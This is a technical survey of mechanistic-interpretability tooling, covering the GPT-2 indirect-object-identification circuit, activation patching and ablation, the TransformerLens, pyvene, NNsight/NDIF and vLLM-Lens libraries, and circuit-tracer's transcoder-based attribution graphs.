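# Software for mechanistic interpretability: showing computation paths, testing circuit explanations and proving properties over sets of inputs

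## Circuits, interventions and the case for shared tools

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody writes down what those numbers compute. Researchers therefore study a trained network much as a programmer would study a compiled program without its source code, by taking it apart, guessing what the parts do and testing the guesses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling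 it.

Researchers worked out the early explanations by hand, one behaviour at a time. The best known concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues called this task indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause.

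A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues scored the task by the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive value means that the model favours the right name, and a difference of *d* means odds of e^*d* to 1 between the two. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it favoured the right name 99.3% of the time. That percentage is so high partly because the score ignores every other word. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported that the model's accuracy on IOI was 79.7%, presumably because the model often ranks some third word first.

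### A transformer as a computation graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. For each token in the text, it keeps a vector that starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Twelve layers then add to that vector in turn. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

Each layer has two kinds of part. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of the vectors there to the current position, with the heaviest weights counting most. (When a head puts a large weight on a token, researchers say that it "attends" to that token.) An MLP layer is a small feed-forward network that transforms each position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write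 layer ℓ as

h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h is the residual stream and Attn is the sum of the layer's heads. Unrolling this over all the layers gives

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k=1..ℓ} [Attn_k(h_{k−1}) + MLP_k(h′_k)]

The residual stream at any depth is the original encoding plus everything that earlier components have added. A head in layer 9 can therefore use the output of a head in layer 2 directly, without the layers in between having to pass it on.

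Researchers can draw the network as a computation graph. The nodes are components, which are parts the researcher chooses to treat as single units, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron. A component's activation is the vector it produces on a given input. An edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour.

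The graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which makes 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each head takes in the residual stream separately as queries and keys, which together set the attention weights, and as values, which supply the content it moves. Each pair therefore has three edges, for a total of 28,512 between heads alone. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of about 32,000 edges when the MLP layers, input and output are included.

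Heads and neurons are convenient nodes because they are already parts of the architecture, but they are often poor units of explanation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a learned unit, that responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as "this name has occurred before". A circuit's nodes can be features, components or a mixture of both.

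### Patching and ablation

Drawing all 32,000 edges does not show which of them matter in the Mary and John example. To find out, researchers intervene on the model while it runs. In patching, they replace one activation, usually with the same component's value on a different input, and measure how the output changes.

We use a second prompt with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer: "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". We run the model on this prompt and store the activations. Then we run it on the Mary-and-John prompt, but replace one head's output at the last position with its stored value and let the rest of the model compute as usual. The numbers below are fictitious. Head 9.9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero.

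| Run on the Mary-and-John prompt | Logit "Mary" | Logit "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.0 | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| Head 9.9 patched | 14.6 | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| Head 10.7 patched | 16.9 | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| Some uninvolved head patched | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

Patching head 9.9 reduces the original difference of 3.6 by 1.7, so on this prompt the head carried information that favoured "Mary". Patching head 10.7 raises the difference, so its normal output works against the right answer. Both effects have the same sign as those Wang and colleagues found for these heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls patching in this direction, from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, "noising", and treats a drop in performance as evidence that the component is necessary. Patching from a clean prompt into a corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer.

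An ordinary patch changes everything downstream, so the result mixes a head's direct effect on the output with its effects through later heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate these effects. They hold the other attention heads at their original values, let the altered activation travel along only one chosen path, and measure the logit difference again.

Ablation uses the same kind of replacement to remove a component's information altogether. The replacement value can be:

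- zero (zero ablation);
- the component's average over some set of inputs (mean ablation);
- its value on another input (resample ablation).

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for an activation, and later components may depend on the activation's usual average as a constant. This is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. They switched to mean ablation, which required choosing sentences to average over. An average over IOI sentences removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that some name is repeated, which helps with the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push the model into states it would never reach on real text.

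Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, show that a circuit's score can depend substantially on the ablation method. They tested the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues on a scale where 0 is the score of an empty circuit and 1 is that of the full model. The same circuit scored 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation.

### The IOI circuit and the work behind it

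That circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads. Together they find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the repetition |
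| Induction Heads | 4 | Mark the same repetition by another route, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Carry this information to the last position and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Mostly take over when the Name Movers are missing |

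The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They path-patched each head's direct route to the logits, averaging over more than 200 pairs of sentences, and a few late heads stood out. After examining what those heads attend to, they guessed that the heads copy names. To test this separately, they put a name through a head's copying matrix alone and checked whether it came out among the top five predictions. For these heads it did over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team then looked for the earlier heads that set the queries of these Name Movers and found the S-Inhibition Heads. Next they looked for the heads that supply the S-Inhibition Heads' values, and they continued in this way back towards the input.

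Each round required new patches, another look at attention patterns and an experiment designed for the current hypothesis. Five authors did this for one sentence pattern in one small model and report that they still skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time.

The detail that this bought is impressive. The S-Inhibition Heads turned out to carry two separate pieces of information: where the repeated name first stood, and which name it was. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that change one and leave the other alone, patched the heads' outputs from those sentences, and found that a simple sum fits the results:

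logit difference ≈ 2.31·p + 0.99·t

Here p is 1 when the position information is original and −1 when it is inverted; t is 1 for the original name information, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted name information. When both were inverted, the measured difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position and name information are each close to a feature in the sense above, although the team did not determine exactly how the heads encode them.

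When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because the eight backup heads compensated. They suspect that this compensation results from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. Because other components can compensate in this way, a patch that changes nothing does not prove that the patched component was inactive.

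With every head outside the circuit ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. But the account does not explain the MLP layers, even though the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed. It also covers the model's successes far better than its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that, under mean ablation, the circuit gives the model's own answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those that it gets wrong. When they restored 63 combinations of head and position that the hand-made account had left out, the share of mistakes reproduced on fresh data rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, which shows that much of the missing explanation was in attention heads.

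### Why handwork does not scale

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists ten behaviours that researchers have explained in detail by hand, including comparing years, completing three-letter acronyms and making verbs agree with their subjects. Even GPT-2 small has far more behaviours than these ten.

The number of possible explanations is a bigger obstacle to finding circuits than model size. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) mentions a circuit study of multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that any subnetwork could in principle be the circuit, so the number of candidates grows combinatorially, and researchers can search them only with good hunches about where to look.

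Checking a circuit has the same problem. Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues wanted the circuit and the full model to behave alike whichever part of the circuit they removed from both. But the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads did not expose a failure, but a search for bad cases found subsets whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The most careful hand-made circuit of its day was therefore incomplete by the team's own hardest test.

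Work done on one model also carries over poorly to another. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, again showed a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attend to the two names, so the labels from GPT-2 small cannot simply be reused. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into decomposing the network, describing what the parts do and validating the descriptions. If validation fails, the researcher has to redo one of the earlier steps. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still count researcher time among the main burdens. They add that most circuit-discovery methods explain the choice of a single token, whereas many of the behaviours people worry about unfold over long stretches of output.

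Better tools were an obvious remedy, and when Wang and colleagues published there were few to share. Each paper used its own somewhat improvised techniques, no agreed standard said when a circuit counted as understood, and the good infrastructure mostly sat inside laboratories that did not release it. The wish list was fairly clear:

- code that reduces common operations to a few lines;
- methods that work for many kinds of circuit, where existing ones often detected a single type of head;
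- knowledge of when a technique misleads;
- tests objective enough for other researchers to trust the result;
- automation of the routine steps, and eventually of the search for new circuits.

There was a reasonable argument for going slowly on automatic circuit discovery. Only a handful of circuits in real language models were well understood, so nobody could tell whether an automatic method was finding the right circuit or a plausible wrong one. This is one reason later work keeps using IOI, which has a known circuit to check results against, although that circuit is an imperfect reference.

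### Four jobs for a shared toolset

The most basic job of interpretability software is to show the path from input to prediction. For the Mary-and-John sentence, that path runs from the repeated "John" through the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads to the S-Inhibition Heads, then to the Name Movers and "Mary". A useful tool would draw such a path for a new prompt without researchers having to design new experiments by hand.

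Researchers then have to measure how much of the model's behaviour the explanation accounts for. The IOI circuit does very well on average logit difference but poorly at reproducing the model's errors, so it is very important that people comparing explanations use the same test.

An explanation should also be useful, most obviously for changing the model's behaviour by intervening on the parts it identifies. For example, patching the S-Inhibition Heads reversed the model's preference between two names. But Barez and colleagues warn that even a correct, causally tested mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, and that an intervention that works on one task or model may fail on another.

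The remaining task is to prove that an output property holds for every input in a stated set, which an average cannot do. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports running GPT-2 small on all 9 million sentences that one family of the original templates can produce. The model put the wrong name first for a noticeable share of them, and errors were especially common with the name Lisa. The model does worse outside the templates. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the circuit depends on detecting a repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeats Mary as well ("Mary had a good day"), and the model's rate of preferring the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Running all 9 million sentences was feasible only because the templates have few blanks. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of twenty tokens, so a claim about all of those needs a mathematical argument about the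 network itself.

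## Reading and changing activations: TransformerLens, pyvene and NNsight

To patch head 9.9, a researcher has to copy an activation that the program would otherwise discard and overwrite that activation before later layers use it. An ordinary run of GPT-2 allows neither, so most researchers use hooks, which are functions attached to individual parts of a network. PyTorch, the Python library in which most research models run, calls a hook whenever its part of the network runs and passes it that part's input or output. The hook can store the value or return a different one in its place.

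One hook takes a few lines of code, but an experiment may need hundreds of hooks, and the code rarely carries over to another model. Hugging Face, the site from which most researchers download open models, provides separate code for each architecture. Layer 9 is `transformer.h[9]` in GPT-2 and `model.layers[9]` in Llama. Some activations have no name. GPT-2's code computes a layer's twelve heads together and puts their results side by side in a vector of 768 numbers, so the result of head 9.9 is numbers 576 to 639 of that vector. The libraries TransformerLens, pyvene and NNsight handle this bookkeeping, and most of the tools in later sections depend on something like them.

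### TransformerLens: the same names in every model

TransformerLens dates from 2022 and originally solved the naming problem by reimplementing the models. It loaded the weights of every supported model into one transformer implementation, HookedTransformer. The vector entering the first layer was always named `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, and that layer's attention weights were always named `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`. A patching function written for GPT-2 therefore also worked on Llama.

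The drawback was that someone had to fit each new architecture into the shared implementation, and any departure from the original code could introduce a bug. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding models the biggest pain point of the earlier versions. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families at release. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, which runs the original Hugging Face code instead. A small adapter for each architecture records which parts are attention, MLP or normalisation and attaches uniformly named hooks to them. TransformerBridge supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at release.

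The old loader also changed the weights by default. It merged the scaling in normalisation layers into the weights that follow and subtracted averages that have no effect on the output probabilities. This simplifies some analyses, such as splitting a logit into contributions from different components, but the intermediate activations no longer equal those of the original model. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the bridge changes the weights only if the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Rerunning an old notebook without that call can therefore give the same predictions from different activations, and vectors saved under one setting are unsuitable for patching into a run under the other.

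TransformerLens's move to version 3 is unfinished. Larson released the bridge without the old options for splitting a model across several GPUs, and put their replacement on a three-month roadmap. HookedTransformer still works but is due to be removed in the next major version. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, which is built on TransformerLens and still uses the 2.x series.

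### pyvene: the intervention as a saved object

In TransformerLens, an intervention is a Python function in the researcher's code. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) was designed to make interventions easier to share. The user writes a short configuration that specifies the layer, the component and the operation (replacing the activation, adding to it or just collecting it). The library attaches the hooks, and one command uploads the altered model to Hugging Face, where others can load it.

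This is useful because small choices in an intervention can change the result a lot. The IOI circuit, for example, scored differently under mean and resample ablation. But the configuration alone may not be enough for a colleague to repeat an experiment. In most of Wu and colleagues' examples, the user supplies the prompts and token positions separately when running the model, and in a few, the individual dimensions as well.

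pyvene also makes it easy to chain interventions. In one example, Wu and colleagues ran GPT-2 on "The language of Spain is" and copied the layer-3 activation at "language" into a run on "The capital of Italy is". They then took the layer-10 activation at "is" from that altered run and put it into a third run, on "The capital of Spain is". "Italian" appeared among the top five predictions, as it should if the first patch had turned the question into one about the language of Italy.

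pyvene also works on recurrent networks, which run the same component at each step of a sequence. An ordinary hook would fire at every step, so pyvene counts the calls and acts only at the chosen one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this flexibility makes the library less efficient, and they left multi-GPU support for later.

### NNsight and NDIF: sending the experiment to the model

Neither design helps a researcher who cannot load the model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on the internals of open models in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Much better open models were available by then, so the team suspects that hardware and engineering obstacles were part of the reason researchers didn't study them.

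Their solution has two parts. NNsight is a library for writing experiments in ordinary PyTorch style, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large models loaded and runs those experiments on them. Here is the IOI patch in simplified NNsight code, where `heads(9)` stands for the vector of head outputs in layer 9:

```
with model.trace(remote=True) as run:              # run this block on NDIF
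    with run.invoke("When Alice and Tom ... Paul gave a drink to"):
        stored = heads(9)[last, head_9]            # read head 9.9 at the last position
    with run.invoke("When Mary and John ... John gave a drink to"):
        heads(9)[last, head_9] = stored            # overwrite it in this run: the patch
        score = logits[last]                       # scores for every possible next token
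        diff = (score["Mary"] - score["John"]).save()   # send back only this number
print(diff)                                        # the patched logit difference
```

In the design of the 2024 paper, NNsight does not execute the indented lines as Python reaches them. It records them as an intervention graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues start from the model's own computation graph,

C = (V, A, E)

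where V contains values, A contains operations and E connects them. (This graph is finer than the ones researchers draw for circuits, because every value and operation gets its own node.) The user's code forms a second graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of edges join it to the model:

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model into the user's code, like the line that reads head 9.9. A setter carries a value back, like the line that overwrites it. The combined graph must not contain a loop. An experiment can therefore copy a value from layer 2 to layer 9 within a run, but cannot use layer 9's output to change layer 2 in the same run, because layer 2 has already finished.

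The request then travels as follows.

1. NNsight downloads only the model's configuration and builds a skeleton with the right shapes but no weights. The researcher's laptop never holds the model.
2. Inside the `with` block, each reference to an activation returns a placeholder, and each operation on a placeholder adds a node to the intervention graph. NNsight can test the operations on dummy data to catch mismatched shapes before anything runs.
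3. At the end of the block, NNsight writes the graph as JSON, a common text format, and sends it to NDIF, which places it in a queue.
4. NDIF has already loaded the model. If the model is too large for one GPU, NDIF splits the weights into shards on many GPUs. Shard 0 receives the request and passes the whole graph to the others.
5. The shards run the model together. When the graph needs an activation that is spread over several GPUs, NDIF assembles the full vector, applies the user's operation and divides the result again.
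6. Shard 0 collects the values marked with `.save()` and puts them in a store. The researcher's computer gets a notification, downloads them and fills in `diff`.

Researchers can share one loaded copy of the model because their interventions do not permanently alter it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Arbitrary code makes sharing a copy unsafe, so each user needs their own.

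NNsight has since changed how it executes the block. According to the documentation for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight*, it now captures the block's source code and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses at each `.output` until the model has computed the value. Users work with real activations instead of placeholders, but must request them in the order the model computes them. An automated summary of a January 2026 code change to NNsight (2026) describes remote requests as carrying source code too, which lets the researcher and the server use different versions of Python. If so, the safety of sharing depends more on what the server allows that code to do than it did when requests were graphs of known operations.

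### Speed and sharing

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the IOI patch on a batch of 32 prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, NNsight, pyvene, TransformerLens and a fourth library, baukit, all took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds, so patching speed was no reason to choose one over another. But TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 5 or 6 for the others, probably because the version tested converted the weights to its own format.

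Remote execution makes more of a difference. The table gives times in seconds for NNsight on the researchers' own H100 GPUs and through NDIF.

| Model | Setup, own GPUs | Setup, NDIF | One patched batch, own GPUs | One patched batch, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

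NDIF saves time only because the model is already loaded. The patch itself was slower through NDIF for every model. By these figures, someone with enough GPUs to hold the model would save time by running it locally after about 27 batches for OPT 66B and about 114 for Llama 3.1 70B. NDIF mainly helps people who don't have the GPUs. The largest model that the 2024 paper describes on NDIF is Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up about 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than ten 80 GB GPUs can hold.

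The service also avoids sending large activations back and forth. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers. Petals was about as fast for ordinary inference but much slower for patching, because the user has to download the activations, change them and upload them again.

Sharing a model saves memory but not computation. When the team simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B, the median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, because NDIF ran the requests one after another. The team planned to merge several users' requests into a single run but had not yet done so.

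### The European pilot

In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small university could run such a service. They installed the NDIF software on a server with eight 48 GB GPUs in Ansbach, Germany, and gave 16 researchers from seven countries free access in May and June 2025. The participants mostly used GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and occasionally a 70-billion-parameter one.

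The installation worked and received over 700 requests on its busiest day. But the software could not put two models on one GPU. Even GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, occupied a whole GPU. The two DeepSeek models took two and five, so these three models used all of the server's GPUs. Models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed.

Users also complained that downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes, which is plausible given their size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model outputs 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 layers for every token. This comes to about 1.3 MB per token, so saving all the layer outputs for 100,000 tokens means downloading about 130 GB. The IOI code above avoids such large downloads by calculating the logit difference on the server.

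Participants rated onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and about half estimated that they had saved 10–30% of their time. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people gave feedback, and the percentages they report are consistent with just six respondents. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how much time the service saves, though it is decent evidence that a university can host it.

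### Larger models in 2026

By 2026, speed had become a reason to choose one tool over another, at least for studies that need models to generate a lot of text. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), from a UK government code repository, provides access to activations in vLLM, a program designed to serve language models quickly. Its developers compared tools by recording one layer's activations while OPT 30B generated 1,000 completions. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's own vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens.

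The developers ran this comparison on the cluster they had tuned their tool for. They also tried an unreleased version of NNsight, which matched theirs on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four, so the gap may not last. The size of model they could handle is more impressive. On 16 H100 GPUs, they tested three lie-detection probes (small classifiers trained to read a property from activations) on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes. As released, however, vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream, so a researcher who wanted to patch head 9.9 would have to extend it first.

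### What access leaves open

All of these tools need the model's weights, so NDIF cannot give outside researchers access to GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer such access themselves without releasing weights. Until then, independent researchers have to test their explanations on open models and hope that the results carry over to closed ones.

Researchers also need to check that a tool's version of a model matches the original. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* describes such a comparison for Mixtral, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". Tiny rounding differences can change which experts process each token. With HookedTransformer in half precision, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is negligible next to an IOI logit difference of 3.56 but could matter when two answers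 are nearly tied. TransformerBridge avoids this source of error by running the original code, and its developers test each adapter against Hugging Face's outputs. vLLM has its own implementations of the models, so the same check is worthwhile there.

Access to every activation does not by itself explain how a model works. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with Pythia-6.9B and sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". Probes trained to predict the pronoun's gender from the activations at each layer and token position reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere. They then swapped a single learned direction between a "John" sentence and a "Sarah" sentence, and this changed the pronoun at far fewer places. Many activations from which gender could be read had little effect on the model's choice of "he" or "she", so a researcher who had only read the activations would have wrongly concluded that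 most of the network was involved in that choice, when only a small part was.

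## Drawing the path to one prediction: circuit-tracer

A researcher can use a library such as NNsight to change any activation in a model, but still has to decide which ones are worth changing. The open-source library circuit-tracer helps with this decision by computing an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's weighted edges estimate how much each token and feature contributed to later features and to the predicted next token.

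The method comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme then wrote circuit-tracer for open models, and Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, a website for looking up features. Anthropic announced both in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) and cautioned that the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps.

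Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the *circuit-tracer* library on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, continues it with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. It might also have memorised that Austin goes with Dallas in sentences about capitals. Both routes give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one it used.

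### Replacing the MLP layers

Since single neurons are often poor units of explanation, circuit-tracer uses features as nodes. It gets them from transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLP layers. A transcoder takes the vector x that enters an MLP layer at one token, computes the activations a of many features, and adds up what the active features write:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

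Each feature has an encoder vector in W_enc, which is the direction in x that activates it, and a decoder vector in W_dec, which it adds to the output. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training pushes ŷ towards the real MLP output y while keeping most features inactive. Ameisen and colleagues minimise

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_{ℓ,i} tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

where ℓ runs over layers, d_i stands for the decoder vectors of feature i, and λ and c are settings. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a feature that is clearly active costs about the same however strongly it responds.

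A per-layer transcoder (PLT) replaces one MLP layer and writes only to that layer's output. This tends to produce long chains, because models often strengthen the same information over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features in a row that all stood for Copenhagen. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

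ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

The CLT reduced the Copenhagen chain to features in layer 1. On a capital-analogy prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output was 2.3 edges long with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

Shorter paths are easier to read but can misdescribe the model. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

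### Fitting the substitute to one prompt

Replacing every MLP layer with transcoder features gives a replacement model that can run on its own. With the largest CLT, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's top prediction matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher. Still, the replacement model changes half of these predictions, which makes it a poor basis for explaining any particular one.

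For this reason, the method corrects the substitute separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the scaling factors in its normalisation layers and its MLP outputs.
2. At every layer and token, add the difference y − ŷ between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output. Each difference becomes an error node in the graph.
3. Hold the attention weights and scaling factors at their recorded values.

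The result, called a local replacement model, exactly reproduces all the original model's activations and logits on this prompt, but only because step 2 adds back whatever the transcoders missed. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it further away.

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If an important path leads back to one, the trace ends there, and the researcher does not learn what the missing computation was or which tokens it depended on.

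Holding attention fixed leaves out even more, because the graph shows what information a head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended to that token. This would be a serious gap for IOI, where a graph could show "Mary" reaching the last position but omit the S-Inhibition Heads' effect on attention. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG". The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention.

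Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method for explaining attention patterns through features and adding the explanations to attribution graphs. This is possible because a head's raw attention score is the product of a query from one position and a key from another. If the residual stream at both positions is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features. Hanna and colleagues list attention patterns among the things they still want to add to circuit-tracer.

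### Calculating the edges

With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The direct effect of one feature on another is therefore linear, and the edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the source's activation on this prompt, and w_{s→t} is the change in the target's input for each unit of that activation. For PLTs,

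w_{s→t} = d_sᵀ J e_t

where d_s is the source's decoder vector and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from the source's layer and position to the target's. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its edge adds up this product over all of them that come before the target. The total input to a feature, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

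h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}

circuit-tracer works backwards from the output. By default it starts from the ten likeliest next tokens, or from fewer if they already make up 95% of the probability. A single backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges, and the library repeats this for the features. Users can also start from the difference between two logits, such as "Mary" and "John".

The table shows a miniature graph for the Dallas prompt. Its numbers are illustrative, and each error node in it is a separate node.

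| Target | Incoming edges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | token "Dallas" 4.0; error node 1.0 | 5.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | token "capital" 3.0; error node 1.0 | 4.0 |
| "Sports teams" feature | token "Dallas" 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Say Austin" feature | "Texas" 5.0 × 0.6 = 3.0; "say a capital" 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0; error node 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Logit for "Austin" | "say Austin" 6.0 × 1.0 = 6.0; "Texas" 5.0 × 0.2 = 1.0; "sports teams" 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5; error node 2.5 | 10.0 |

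A researcher can test this graph by switching off "Texas". If the graph is right, "say Austin" should fall from 6.0 to 3.0. The logit should then fall from 10.0 to 6.0, because it loses 3.0 through "say Austin" and 1.0 through the direct edge.

### Pruning and labelling the graph

Real graphs are much larger. Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs have on the order of a hundred active features per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the method ignores the signs of the edges and converts each node's incoming edges into shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along every path to the output and adds up the results. If P is the matrix of shares, this amounts to

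B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

In the miniature graph, "say Austin" supplies 0.6 of the logit's input. "Texas" has an influence of 0.4, with 0.1 from its direct edge and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through "say Austin". "Say a capital" has an influence of 0.2 and "sports teams" has 0.05. The library ranks nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total. With the usual threshold of 0.8, and ignoring the tokens, it would keep "say Austin", "Texas", "say a capital" and the largest error node.

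Ameisen and colleagues show what the threshold does to the graph of another acronym prompt:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of inputs that do not come from error nodes, with inputs to influential nodes counting more. In this table, nodes that pruning removed also count as errors. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens, so an error anywhere along a path lowers the score. Before pruning, the miniature graph has a completeness score of 0.79 and a replacement score of 0.52.

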